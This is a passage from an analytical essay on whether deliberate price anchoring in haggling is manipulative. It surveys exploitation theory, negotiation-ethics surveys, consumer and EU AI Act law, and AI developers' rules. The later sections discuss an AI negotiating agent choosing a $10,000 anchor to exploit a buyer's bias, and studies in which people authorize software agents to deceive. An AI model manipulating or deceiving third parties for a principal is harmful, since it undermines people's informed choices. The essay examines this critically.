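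It also matters whether the weaker party could have improved. Learning prices would have helped the buyer more than learning about anchoring. Part of her weakness is poor preparation, for which she bears some responsibility. The rest is harder to correct, like a boxer's slow reflexes. Boxers take advantage of an opponent's slow reflexes, but their sport has weight classes and a referee who can stop the fight.

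The defense that anchoring is a bargaining skill holds for the part of the anchor's effect that ordinary preparation would have removed. It is least convincing when the seller chooses buyers because they are easy to sway, since he then profits from a weakness he looked for as well as from being the better bargainer.

### A fair price, unfairly obtained

*Exploitation* (Wertheimer and Zwolinski, 2001), an earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry, defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, which can happen even when the victim gains. In its example, a shopkeeper raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after a blizzard, and a customer buys one because it is worth more than $30 to her. If he exploits her, it is because she pays too much, although she is better off than she would be without the shovel.

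The car buyer is in the same position, since she gains $1,200 even at $7,800. Some philosophers think this rules out serious wrongdoing. The "non-worseness claim" holds that dealing with someone can't be morally worse than refusing to deal with her, provided one has the right to refuse, both sides benefit and consent, and nobody else suffers. The seller had no duty to sell this woman his car, so on this view selling it to her for $7,800 can't be worse than keeping it. Guzmán and Munger (2019), in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, accept that this is a serious moral consideration but say it can conflict with the demand that exchanges be truly voluntary.

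Wertheimer and Zwolinski point out that a sale can be compared with alternatives other than no sale. The shopkeeper could have sold the shovel for $15, which would have left the customer better off. Similarly, the car buyer would have been better off paying $7,000, which the seller would have accepted. The non-worseness claim also assumes consent, and a critic of version B can say that the buyer's consent was defective because she didn't know her judgment was being influenced. Wertheimer and Zwolinski count coercion and fraud as defects of consent, but the seller has committed neither.

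To decide whether a price is unfair, one needs a standard of comparison. One such standard is an equal division of the surplus, which here means a price of $7,500, midway between $6,000 and $9,000. By that standard, the unanchored price of $7,000 is $500 too low and the anchored price of $7,800 is only $300 too high, so the anchor made the division more equal. The encyclopedia expresses doubt that equal division can explain every case of exploitation. A hiker dying of thirst who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water may gain far more from the deal than the seller does, yet many people think the seller exploits her.

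Wertheimer and Zwolinski find it more promising, though not free of problems, to compare the price with the one a hypothetical competitive market would produce if people had relatively complete information. Suppose that market would price cars like this one between $6,900 and $7,900, depending on small differences in condition. On their account, a mutually beneficial deal is exploitative only if its outcome is unfair, so the seller doesn't exploit the buyer at either $7,000 or $7,800, since both fall within the range. But if the market would price this particular car at $7,000, a buyer who paid $7,800 has overpaid by $800. They think exploitation probably also requires a defect in the process, and the anchor may be that defect.

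Under other definitions, exploitation depends on how a deal is reached. Wertheimer and Zwolinski quote J. L. Hill's definition, under which an offer is exploitative if it creates or takes advantage of a recognized psychological vulnerability that disturbs a person's ability to reason effectively. Version B arguably fits that description at any price. But so would many discounts and countdown clocks, and Hill's definition doesn't specify how much a person's reasoning must be disturbed.

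A seller can get a normal price wrongfully. If the seller in version C invents two sales and gets $7,400, the buyer has paid a reasonable price, but he has still deceived her. The fairness of the price doesn't excuse the lie, and it wouldn't excuse deliberate anchoring if anchoring her were wrong in itself. But she can't cite an unfair price as evidence that the anchoring was wrong.

The range of prices people pay is also a poor guide to what an informed market would produce. If most used-car sellers open high and most buyers don't know how this affects them, anchoring has already raised the going rate. A buyer who pays $7,800 may then find that her neighbours paid about the same and conclude that she got a fair deal.

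## Surveys of which bargaining tactics people accept

Some defences of the seller in version B depend on what people expect and tolerate when they haggle. If a shared convention can make a tactic permissible, the buyer has less reason to complain when nearly everyone accepts high opening offers. Researchers have surveyed people about bargaining tactics for decades and found wide approval of high opening offers. But those who approve may never have considered how an opening offer affects the other side's judgment.

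### Five groups of tactics

The best-known questionnaire comes from Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue's *Extending and testing a five factor model of ethical and unethical bargaining tactics* (2000). MBA students on a negotiation course rated the appropriateness of 30 tactics on a seven-point scale. The mediator Phyllis Pollack reports in *How SINS ful Are You?* that the respondents were 762 first-year students with an average age of 26.5 and about four years of work experience. The researchers used factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together, and found five groups of tactics. A shorter questionnaire of 16 tactics, called Self-reported Inappropriate Negotiation Strategies (SINS), now measures these groups.

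Most of the examples below come from an older list by Lewicki, which *Predicting Competitive-Unethical Negotiating Behavior and Its Consequences* (Volkema, Fleck and Hofmeister, 2010) summarizes.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Traditional competitive bargaining | Making an exaggerated first offer |
| Attacking an opponent's network | Discrediting a negotiator with his superiors |
| Misrepresentation | Misstating facts to support one's position |
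| Misuse of information | Feigning friendship to extract information |
| False promises | Promising something one will not deliver |

Lewicki and Robinson had already collected ratings from 736 MBA students at Harvard and 320 at Ohio State, all taking a negotiation course. According to Ohio State University's *MBA Students Have Clear Ideas Of What Is Ethical In Negotiations* (1998), an opening demand "far greater than what one really hopes to settle for" averaged 5.84 out of 7, while intentionally misrepresenting facts to support one's position averaged 1.99. The seller in version C does the latter when he invents two sales of similar cars. The students therefore found a high opening far more acceptable than a lie. Volkema and colleagues report that people often find traditional competitive tactics more acceptable than any of the other four groups of tactics, which include false promises.

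Pollack describes the traditional group as covering "anchoring", which is a generous reading. The tactic the students rated was only making a demand well above what the negotiator hopes to get, and its description didn't mention any effect on anyone's judgment.

### How widely the pattern holds

Approval of questionable tactics varies between countries, but the order differs from survey to survey. In the survey at Harvard and Ohio State, American students accepted most tactics more readily than foreign students did. In the 2000 study, as Pollack summarizes it, western Europeans were the most accepting in four of the five groups, and North Americans were less accepting than students from the Pacific Rim. Xiao and Ma (2015) surveyed over 600 business students for *Business ethics in Canada, China and Taiwan* and found those from mainland China and Taiwan more accepting than Canadians.

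The nationality of the other party can matter too. Cambridge Judge Business School (2015) reported a study of how likely people were to use questionable tactics. Americans averaged 2.75 when they faced other Americans and 3.00 when they faced Chinese counterparts. Chinese participants averaged 4.06 with other Chinese and 3.92 with Americans. The two nationalities differed from each other much more than either changed its behavior with foreigners. But an average over many questionable tactics is weak evidence about high openings, because people in different places may accept those equally even if they disagree about lying.

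In the 2000 study, women were less accepting than men of four groups of tactics, which included lies and false promises. Men and women did not differ over traditional competitive bargaining, which includes inflated demands.

Most of these respondents were business students, but Stefanidis, Banai and Richter surveyed 233 employees from various industries in Lima for *Employee attitudes toward questionable negotiation tactics*. In the employees' answers, the tactics fell into three groups, pretending, deceiving and lying, which seemed to differ in severity. This suggests that working people outside the United States also distinguish among doubtful tactics instead of accepting or rejecting them all.

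Experience has mixed effects. In the American surveys, older students and those with longer careers approved of fewer tactics. Students who had negotiated before were less accepting of traditional competitive bargaining but more accepting of the third group of tactics, which Pollack lists as false promises and Robinson and colleagues as misrepresentation. If practice simply taught people that high opening offers are normal, experienced negotiators should have rated them more acceptable.

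In *Lying and Smiling*, Fulmer, Barry and Long (2009) compared informational deception, which misstates facts such as a negotiator's needs or preferences, with emotional deception, which misrepresents how the negotiator feels. People judged emotional deception more appropriate. This suggests they would judge a buyer who feigns disappointment at $10,000 less harshly than one who falsely claims to have found a cheaper car. Deliberate anchoring fits neither category, since the seller in version B need not misrepresent any fact or feeling.

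Attitudes seem to carry over into behaviour. Volkema and colleagues had 66 graduate students negotiate a property lease in pairs by e-mail, over seven issues including rent, renovations and parking. Negotiators' attitudes towards competitive and unethical tactics helped predict how much they used them, as did the other side's behaviour. A rating of 5.84 for inflated demands is therefore probably a fair guide to what these students would do as sellers, but not to how they would feel as buyers.

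### Influence that people do not notice

The psychologist Magda Osman has studied what lay people think of influence outside awareness, which is closer to the critics' complaint about version B. In an article republished by Medical Xpress (2023), she describes a 2018 study that collected examples of psychological manipulation from people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. About 45 percent of the examples came from marketing and advertising, especially subliminal advertising. Another 19 percent came from research, such as the use of placebos, 7 percent from political campaigning, and 4 percent each from social media and hypnotherapy. People typically described methods that subtly change moods or thoughts, leading someone to a choice they have not consciously consented to. One example is a shop that pipes out the smell of fresh bread.

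A customer may notice an anchor, like the smell of bread, without noticing what it does. But haggling was not among the five most common sources of examples. Perhaps people don't think of haggling as manipulation, or don't know that an asking price can work this way.

Later studies asked for more detailed judgments. *Folk beliefs about where manipulation outside of awareness occurs* asked 961 people in 27 countries to each describe an occasion when they suspected that someone had manipulated them unconsciously, then rate it for awareness and free choice, among other things. In three further studies, reported in *Public perceptions of manipulations on behavior outside of awareness*, Osman and Bechlivanidis supplied the situations instead. Participants, 222 of them in the first study, rated how far each situation involved manipulation without awareness. They also rated how much free choice,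 conscious control and responsibility the person kept, and how satisfied or concerned they felt.

The researchers supplied the word "manipulation" in all these studies. The answers show where people expect hidden manipulation, but not whether they would use the word unprompted for a seller who picks a number for its anchoring effect.

However, people do not treat hidden influence and free choice as opposites. In experiments with 198 and 100 participants, Osman asked people to rate how much various influences worked unconsciously and how much the resulting behaviour was under conscious control. They rated conscious control higher than unconscious influence in political settings, but lower in therapy. A car buyer might similarly say that the anchor influenced her but that she still chose freely.

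In *Free Will*, Osman concludes that people want to keep believing they are free, and that how much of this belief they keep depends on what is at stake. Sometimes they decide that no manipulation is happening, or that they are immune to it. Wilson's students similarly thought an anchor affected other people more than themselves. Someone who believes she is immune may approve of high opening offers because she expects them to cost other people money.

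### Instructions to a software negotiator

Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, adapted the SINS questionnaire to find out which tactics people would let a software agent use for them. Their version lists 17 tactics, each rated from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). They gave it to Americans recruited online in three studies, of 741, 173 and 190 people. In the first two, some participants imagined programming an agent and others imagined negotiating for themselves.

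| Group of tactics | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough bargaining, including a high opening | 5.18 | 5.23 | 4.96 |
| Withholding information | 5.09 | 5.12 | 5.19 |
| Positive emotion, such as showing sympathy | 4.87 | 5.14 | 5.23 |
| Misrepresentation | 3.69 | 3.54 | 3.77 |
| Negative emotion, such as strategic anger | 3.40 | 3.20 | 3.72 |

These respondents, who were not on a negotiation course, also rated tough bargaining well above misrepresentation. But the gap was about 1.5 points, compared with nearly 4 between the two tactics in the MBA survey. The surveys asked about different kinds of lies, which may explain part of the difference. Two of the three misrepresentation tactics here concern a negotiator's own goals and alternatives, and Dees and Cramton found people tolerant of lies about such matters of private value. The MBA students had rated misrepresenting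 facts in general.

The finding that people prefer emotional deception to informational deception also does not hold for every tactic in the table. People readily authorize an agent to seem sympathetic, but they like strategic anger even less than misrepresentation. They may tolerate emotional tactics partly because some are pleasant, though not all tactics that express positive emotion are deceptive.

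Mell and colleagues combined misrepresentation, withholding and negative emotion into a single measure of deception. People who imagined programming an agent scored 4.17 on it, against 3.86 for those who imagined bargaining in person. The second study found a similar difference (4.00 against 3.74), but with fewer participants it was not statistically significant. Earlier work by de Melo and colleagues had suggested that people act more fairly through software.

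Among people who imagined negotiating themselves, those who rated themselves more experienced were more willing to deceive. Experience had no reliable relationship with willingness to deceive among people programming an agent, because novices were nearly as willing as experts to let software deceive for them. This suggests that an inexperienced principal, like the seller in version D, may authorize tactics that he would hesitate to use himself. But the deception measure excludes high openings, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would let an agent open higher than they would themselves.

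In the third study, participants programmed an agent, negotiated for ten minutes with what they believed was another participant's agent, and then revised their own agent's instructions. The negotiation covered 20 items with different point values. Some of the opposing agents began by demanding nearly everything and conceded slowly, while others made fair offers throughout. None lied or withheld information. Participants who faced a tough agent averaged 24.7 points, compared with 30.0 for those who faced a fair one.

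*Welcome to the Real World*, by Mell, Lucas and Gratch, appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment and breaks down how the instructions changed. Average approval of misrepresentation rose from 3.63 to 4.09 after a tough opponent and fell from 3.96 to 3.84 after a fair one. Approval of tough bargaining did not change. An honest agent that opened high thus seems to have made people more willing to lie, a harm that ratings of the high opening alone would miss. The evidence is not strong, because the two groups started at different levels and ended only a quarter of a point apart, a gap well within chance. On the combined measure of deception, the clearer change was a drop among people who had met a fair agent.

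### From acceptance to permission

These surveys are good evidence that people regard a high opening as normal. A buyer whose only complaint was that the seller had asked for more than the seller expected to get would receive little sympathy. This evidence supports one premise of the defence from convention, but it doesn't settle version B.

The questionnaire item about making "an opening demand that is far greater" than one hopes to settle for applies both to a seller who opens high from habit and to one who has studied anchoring. Respondents cannot indicate that they approve of the first and condemn the second. Mell and colleagues have a similar problem with their own terms. They include high initial offers among "manipulative techniques" in one place, but say elsewhere that tough bargaining does not involve manipulation as such.

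The MBA ratings are even harder to interpret because some students may have learned about anchoring on their course and had it in mind when they rated high openings favorably. If so, their approval would bear directly on version B, but it would come from people who know the tactic and expect to use it. They resemble the psychology teacher in the earlier example more than the lifelong haggler, and they cannot accept a hidden risk on the haggler's behalf. The online respondents were less specialized, but they too were deciding how to treat an opponent rather than what treatment they would accept.

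Even well-informed approval would not prove that the tactic is permissible. If most car dealers approved of hiding accident damage, buyers would still have a complaint. Approval is stronger evidence when it comes from people who understand the tactic and could lose by it.

A better survey would describe the used-car sale and change only the seller's reason for asking $10,000. One group would read that he always starts high. Another would read that he chose the figure because a high first number tends to raise what people think is fair, even when they reject that number, and that he expects the buyer not to know about this effect. A third group would read about the invented sales, as a benchmark for a clear wrong. All three groups would learn that the buyer paid $7,800 and would have paid $7,000 after a lower opening price. Each person should see only one version, since comparing two would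 prompt them to look for a moral difference.

The researchers should ask whether the buyer has any complaint against the seller before asking whether he manipulated her and whether he acted wrongly. This order would keep the word "manipulation" from influencing the first answer, and separate questions would let people call the tactic manipulative but acceptable. Half of each group should imagine being the buyer and half the seller. If ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, about 140 people per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point difference between the habitual opening and the calculated one. Comparing buyers with sellers within each group would take more people.

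Another group of respondents could read that the seller told an AI agent to get the best price and that the agent chose $10,000 as an anchor. The survey should include people who have recently bought a used car from a stranger, because the defence that anchoring is an accepted convention depends on what such buyers would accept.

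## What laws, professional codes and AI developers' rules permit

Written rules show where lawmakers, professional bodies and AI companies have drawn the line between hard bargaining and wrongdoing. They don't prove that the line is in the right place, since lawmakers may tolerate a tactic only because they could not police it. Enforcing a rule takes evidence, and a buyer can prove what a seller told her about a car far more easily than she can prove why he asked $10,000 for it.

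### American rules on what negotiators may say

The clearest permission for hard bargaining appears in a code for lawyers. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact or law to a third person while representing a client. Hendlin notes in *The New Rule 4.1* that in November 2018 California joined the other 49 states in adopting some version of the rule.

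An official comment excludes much ordinary haggling from the rule. Under the version in the Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, negotiators by convention do not ordinarily take "estimates of price or value placed on the subject of a transaction" or a party's settlement intentions as statements of material fact. Under another comment, a lawyer generally has no duty to inform the other side of relevant facts.

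Suppose the owner of the used car has a lawyer sell it for him. If she opens at $10,000, she hardly needs the exemption, because an offer is not a statement of fact about the car. She could probably also say that her client won't go below $8,000, even though he would take $6,000. But she could not use version C, because inventing two sales of similar cars last month is a false statement of fact, not an estimate of value.

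Lawyers disagree about how far the exemption reaches. The law professor Charles Craver writes that the comment "unequivocally acknowledges" that settlement intentions are not material facts, but Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* rejects that reading. The comment says only that such intentions are "ordinarily" not material facts. Hope Todd, writing for the District of Columbia Bar, points out that neither the rule nor its comments define a statement of material fact, and cites data showing that many respondents failed to identify one in a negotiation.

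The exemption also depends on what negotiators generally understand, and the comment doesn't address whether they know that a figure can influence them even after they reject it.

The law of fraud applies to a private seller, although lawyers' codes do not. Broadly, the buyer must show that the seller knowingly made a false statement of material fact to influence her, that she reasonably relied on it, and that she suffered a loss as a result. A fraud claim fails in Version B because the seller makes no false statement.

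The buyer's claim is much stronger in version C, though the last element may be hard to prove. She pays $7,800 in both versions B and C, so the seller could argue that his lie cost her nothing, because naming $10,000 without the lie would have raised the price just as much. That might reduce her damages, but it would not necessarily prevent her from canceling the sale, because American contract law generally lets people cancel a deal that a fraudulent statement helped persuade them to make.

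### When silence is fraud

A seller can sometimes commit fraud by staying silent about a material fact that he had a duty to disclose. Dees and Cramton quote a standard test of materiality, the probability that knowing the fact would alter the transaction. The lowest price a seller would accept easily passes this test, yet courts generally do not treat it as material. One explanation is that a limit is an intention, not a fact, but Dees and Cramton call this sleight of hand, since most states punish some false statements of intention as "promissory fraud". A better explanation, it seems to them, is an older distinction between intrinsic facts, which bear on the nature, title, safety or use of the thing sold, and extrinsic facts, which bear on it only by accident.

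The seller's reason for asking $10,000 is extrinsic under any interpretation of the term. It may also be less material than his limit, since the job applicants in Thorsteinson's study hardly changed their counteroffers when they learned of a tactic.

A negotiator with better access to information can have a legal as well as a moral duty to disclose it. Dees and Cramton quote a legal encyclopedia, *American Jurisprudence*, under which a party must speak if he knows something that the other could not discover by reasonable diligence. They give the example of an art dealer who buys a dusty Monet from a naive owner for $100 without telling her what it is.

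The buyer in version B could have read the research on anchoring, which makes it different from the Monet. Her case would be stronger if she had relied on the seller to judge whether the bargain was a good one, because under the same passage silence is then especially likely to be fraud. Even if the seller had measured this buyer's susceptibility to anchors, a court would have to extend the duty to disclose, because the standard examples concern hidden facts about the thing for sale, not the buyer.

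### Prices that shock a court

American judges can also refuse to enforce a contract they find unconscionable. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a federal appeals court described unconscionability as one party's lack of meaningful choice together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. Courts usually look for defects in both the bargaining and the resulting terms.

An anchor might count as a defect in the bargaining, but $7,800 is nowhere near the kind of price that courts have struck down. In *Jones v. Star Credit* (1969), a New York court intervened when a couple on welfare had agreed to pay $900, before credit charges, for a freezer worth at most $300. The comparison with the car sale is lopsided:

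- Freezer: $900 / $300 = 3.0 times its value
- Car, if it would otherwise have sold for $7,000: $7,800 / $7,000 ≈ 1.1 times

The official comment to the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute on sales that nearly every state has adopted, adds that the doctrine exists to prevent oppression and unfair surprise, not to reverse the results of superior bargaining power. A critic of version B could argue that an unseen influence on one's judgment is an unfair surprise, but judges have more often applied that phrase to terms buried in small print.

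Regulators restrict one kind of anchor, the earlier price quoted in an advertised discount. Under a Federal Trade Commission guide on deceptive pricing, a shop that advertises "was $10,000, now $7,800" offers a false bargain if it set the higher price only to make the reduction look large. The European Union goes further and requires traders who announce a reduction to show the lowest price they charged in at least the previous 30 days. The crossed-out price works on shoppers much as an opening offer does, but the offence lies in what it implies about past prices. The seller in version B implies nothing about what he or anyone else once charged, so these rules do not apply to him.

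### European consumer law and the average consumer

Europe's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 protects consumers from traders, so it applies to a car dealer in Milan but not to a man selling his own car. It forbids misleading practices, aggressive practices and, as a catch-all, practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort what consumers do. A practice must be likely to make the consumer take a "transactional decision" that she would not otherwise have taken. Such decisions include on what terms to buy, so the buyer can complain about paying $7,800 instead of $7,000 even though she would have bought the car either way.

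Courts judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer, a hypothetical person who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) describes the first case in which a national court asked whether this person should be assumed to have cognitive biases.

Compass Banca, an Italian bank, offered borrowers optional insurance against risks unrelated to their loan when they signed for it. Italy's competition authority argued that this presentation exploited a framing bias, because many customers took the loan and the policy for a single package. It wanted the bank to wait seven days between the two signatures. The bank thought this disproportionate and offered other commitments, but the authority fined it €4.7 million for an aggressive practice. On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice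 whether the average consumer was still *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational buyer of economic theory.

The Court replied in November 2024 without using that term. It held that the average consumer can have cognitive biases, but that the risk of a bias does not by itself make a practice unfair. It must be "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice affected the average consumer enough to materially distort her behaviour. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), the Court also held that offering the loan and the policy together does not in itself amount to pressure, even if there is no pause between them and a framing bias is likely. Once an authority has shown that a trader's practice is unfair, it may impose a reasonable cooling-off period unless a less burdensome measure would work as well. According to Lewis Silkin's *European Court considers cognitive bias when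 applying average consumer test* (2024), such framing could also be misleading if the overall presentation deceives people about certain key matters.

A regulator bringing a case against the Milan dealer could not rely on the published experiments alone. De Haan and Linde's Producers show that numbers move people on average, but the Court found that a mere risk of bias was insufficient. The regulator would need to show that this dealer's openings had moved ordinary buyers, and that the buyers had not simply split the difference or taken the figure as evidence. The best proof might be in the dealer's own files, though a dealer who anchors by instinct would have no record of testing his openings. If he had tried $8,000 and $10,000 openings on comparable cars, recorded an $800 difference in the final prices and kept the higher figure for that reason, his records would supply much of the proof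 the regulator needed.

He would also have a decent argument on the merits that a reasonably circumspect buyer checks a car's value before haggling.

The moral defences of anchoring are weakest when the buyer is the student in the earlier example, yet the average-consumer test may not protect that buyer. The Court distinguishes the average consumer from the very credulous or naive one, and a practice that distorts only the naive buyer's behaviour is normally not unfair. The directive makes an exception for identifiable groups whose age, infirmity or credulity makes them especially vulnerable in a way the trader could foresee, but one inexperienced student is not obviously such a group.

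Further European rules may come from the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission intends to use against manipulative design and unfair personalization online. The Commission consulted the public on it in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a text before it becomes binding, which usually takes more than a year, so the dealer's duties remain those of the 2005 directive. Hinrichs and De Hert doubt that the Commission will adopt a more protective view of the consumer, given the recent turn towards deregulation in EU digital law. Because the act focuses on online practices, it would have little effect on a conversation on a dealer's forecourt, though it might well affect online price negotiation.

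### The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems

The EU has a more specific law for version D, where an AI agent picks the $10,000. Article 5 of the AI Act bans a short list of practices. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and require a case-by-case assessment. Pingen (2025) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of annual worldwide turnover.

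Article 5(1)(a) covers an agent's opening offer only if every one of these conditions holds:

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- their objective or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision
- she therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken
- this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

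The European Commission published guidelines on these conditions two days after the bans took effect. It describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices treat a technique as subliminal when the person remains unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects. Read literally, that includes anchoring, because the buyer does not know how the $10,000 figure affects her estimate. The examples, however, suggest a narrower meaning. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) lists subaudible and subvisual cues, embedded images, misdirection and the manipulation of time. People never consciously perceive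 most of these, but the buyer does hear the $10,000 figure.

Anchoring fits better under the second kind of technique, the purposefully manipulative, which Privacy World describes as exploiting cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or other factors that make people susceptible to influence. An agent that chooses a figure for its anchoring effect is exploiting a cognitive bias. An agent that opens high because people in its training data often did is a harder case, like the seller who copies his father.

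Law firms disagree about whether anyone must intend the harm. Privacy World reports that the provider (who supplies the system) or the deployer (who puts it to use) must intend to cause significant harm. Stevens & Bolton state that such intent is sufficient but not necessary, and DLA Piper (2025) states that no human needs to intend any deception, as long as the system itself uses the technique. The Act's wording favours the view that intent is unnecessary, because it covers techniques with the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour. If that is right, regulators can set aside the philosophers' dispute over whether software has intentions, and never having heard of anchoring doesn't help the seller in version D.

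His real protection is that the Act does not impose a deployer's obligations on a private person who uses an AI system for purely personal purposes. This exemption does not cover the company that supplied the agent, and it would not cover a dealer.

The guidelines draw on consumer law for material distortion, as DLA Piper notes, so the reasoning in *Compass Banca* is likely to matter here too. Someone would have to establish that the figure had appreciably impaired the buyer's ability to decide. Showing that such figures tend to do so would not be enough. Stevens & Bolton add that there must be a likely causal link between the technique and the distortion. In the example, the link exists by assumption, because the whole $800 comes from anchoring. In a real sale, an official would have only the price and the transcript to judge whether there was a link.

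Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. Privacy World reports that the harm can be financial. The guidelines set no minimum sum. The relevant factors include the harm's severity, the number and vulnerability of the people affected, and whether the effects accumulate or can be reversed. By those criteria, a one-time loss of $800 doesn't seem significant for a woman who still gains from the deal, but it might be for a buyer who had to borrow the money at a ruinous rate. DLA Piper quotes the guidelines as placing applications that are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm "in principle outside the scope".

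The single sale may be the wrong unit, however. The Act also covers harm to a group of persons, and one agent can serve many sellers. If a chain of dealers used it for 50,000 sales and each buyer lost $800, the total would be

50,000 × $800 = $40,000,000

No individual buyer would be worse off than in the first example, so a dealer could argue that 50,000 insignificant harms do not add up to a significant one. The guidelines' discussion of scale and accumulation weakens that argument, but only a court can settle it.

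The guidelines also include a safe harbour for "lawful persuasion", which DLA Piper summarises as appealing to reason and emotions while explaining the system's objectives and functioning. The agent would come much closer to lawful persuasion if it told the buyer that it worked for the seller, was seeking the highest price and had picked a high figure because it was likely to influence her. The figure would probably still have most of its effect.

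Article 5(1)(b) protects people from AI systems that exploit certain weaknesses. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* lists these as age, disability and a specific social or economic situation. The list does not include susceptibility to anchoring, which nearly everyone has. An agent that sought out buyers in financial trouble and anchored them harder would be more likely to breach the article, again provided that the harm was significant. Tailoring its approach to the buyer would not be enough on its own. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the Commission's view that personalized advertising is "not inherently manipulative" unless it uses forbidden techniques or exploits vulnerabilities. By analogy, an agent may open lower with a buyer who asks for a cheap car, but it risks a breach if it opens higher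 because she is easy to influence.

### Sunstein's right against manipulation

The law already punishes lies, but a gap remains for influence that works on people's judgment without telling them anything false. In *Manipulation: What It Is, Why It's Bad, What to Do About It* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes to fill part of that gap. He regards manipulation as a form of trickery that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, but the legal right he proposes is considerably narrower.

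A statute banning manipulation as such would be vague and would cover a great deal of harmless influence. The law doesn't forbid all manipulation, just as it doesn't forbid every lie or unkindness. Sunstein would therefore begin with practices in which people lose money or time without really agreeing to it, such as fees that appear only at the end of a purchase and subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel. In an earlier article, Sunstein called some manipulation a disguised form of theft.

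Version B is less like theft than a hidden charge is, because the car buyer heard every figure and agreed to pay $7,800, while someone who discovers a hidden charge on her bill never agreed to it. The car buyer's complaint is that the anchor affected how she came to agree. Version B may therefore violate Sunstein's moral right, but it is far from the practices a legislature would ban first. Lawmakers who later wanted to go further would struggle to write a rule against it, because a seller who opens at $10,000 from habit says the same words.

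### What AI developers tell their models

AI companies can regulate a negotiator's reasons for acting in a way that legislatures cannot, because they train the negotiator. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from them. It rules out influencing people with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass their rational agency, and it allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only if they are accurate and relevant. Its rule of thumb is that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

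This is stricter than any of the laws above, because it requires neither a minimum level of harm nor a false statement. It fits version D closely. An agent exploits a psychological weakness, in the plain meaning of the words, if it picks $10,000 because the number will distort the buyer's sense of a fair price, whether she loses $800 or $8. It does not if it picks $10,000 because a keen buyer might pay it, or to leave room for concessions. The disclosure test is less decisive, because an agent could announce a high anchor and still profit from it.

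The constitution also separates Claude's principals from everyone else. Principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude (operators) and the people who use those products. Claude doesn't take orders from outsiders or represent their interests, but it does owe them honesty and consideration. The constitution's standards for a good professional include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf.

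Whether a buyer is Claude's user or a third party depends on how Claude is set up. If the seller asks Claude to write to the buyer for him, he is the user and she is a third party. If a dealer puts Claude on its website and she haggles with it, the dealer is the operator and she is the user. Anthropic lets operators restrict and adjust what Claude does for users but forbids them to turn it against users' basic interests. For example, it says Claude must refuse to create false urgency or exploit emotions. The buyer therefore has firmer protection on the dealer's website than when she receives the seller's message, although the same anchor would affect her in the same way.

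The distinction matters more in OpenAI's Model Spec, which plays a similar role for that company's models. Under the December 2025 version, the assistant must never steer the *user* in pursuit of its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation. An agent that follows a seller's instructions to anchor a buyer is steering someone other than the user, in pursuit of the seller's agenda, so the rule does not clearly cover version D. OpenAI also makes a general commitment not to allow its models to be used for targeted or scaled manipulation. That might apply to the chain with 50,000 sales, but it seems unlikely to apply to one man selling his used car.

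### Loyalty to the client against fairness to the other side

A developer that forbids its agent to exploit biases may prevent it from getting the best price. If the agent in version D passes over $10,000 because that figure would probably sway the buyer, the seller loses $800 over a scruple he may not share and may never hear about.

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate for people. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of the report, cites two people with knowledge of the matter who said that Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The agents might haggle over goods, settle customer-service disputes or negotiate salaries. *AI帮你讨价还价？* (凤凰网, 2026), from a Chinese news site, adds that the company is studying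 "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another on behalf of users with conflicting goals. Anthropic wants agents to be suspicious of opposing agents without becoming paranoid, and is considering how often they should check with the user. The company declined to comment.

Lawyers are a sensible group to ask because their codes already contain this conflict. They must represent clients diligently, yet under an official comment to the American Bar Association's rule on diligence, a lawyer "is not bound" to press for every advantage. A lawyer could therefore decline to anchor a confused buyer without betraying the client. But an agent would not learn from lawyers' rules to avoid anchoring in general, because the comment to Rule 4.1 is so permissive about price talk. If Anthropic copied all of the profession's negotiation norms, its standard would be laxer than the one in its constitution.

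Other professions favour the client more. Colliander reports that Anthropic's own researchers compared AI agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price. They suggested that agents may need something like the licensing exams that brokers and advisers take, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client. A duty to seek the best price makes sense for shares, because the broker trades in a market and cannot influence a particular seller's judgment. Applied to a used car, the same duty would push the agent towards $10,000, at least until an ambitious opening became likely to lose the sale.

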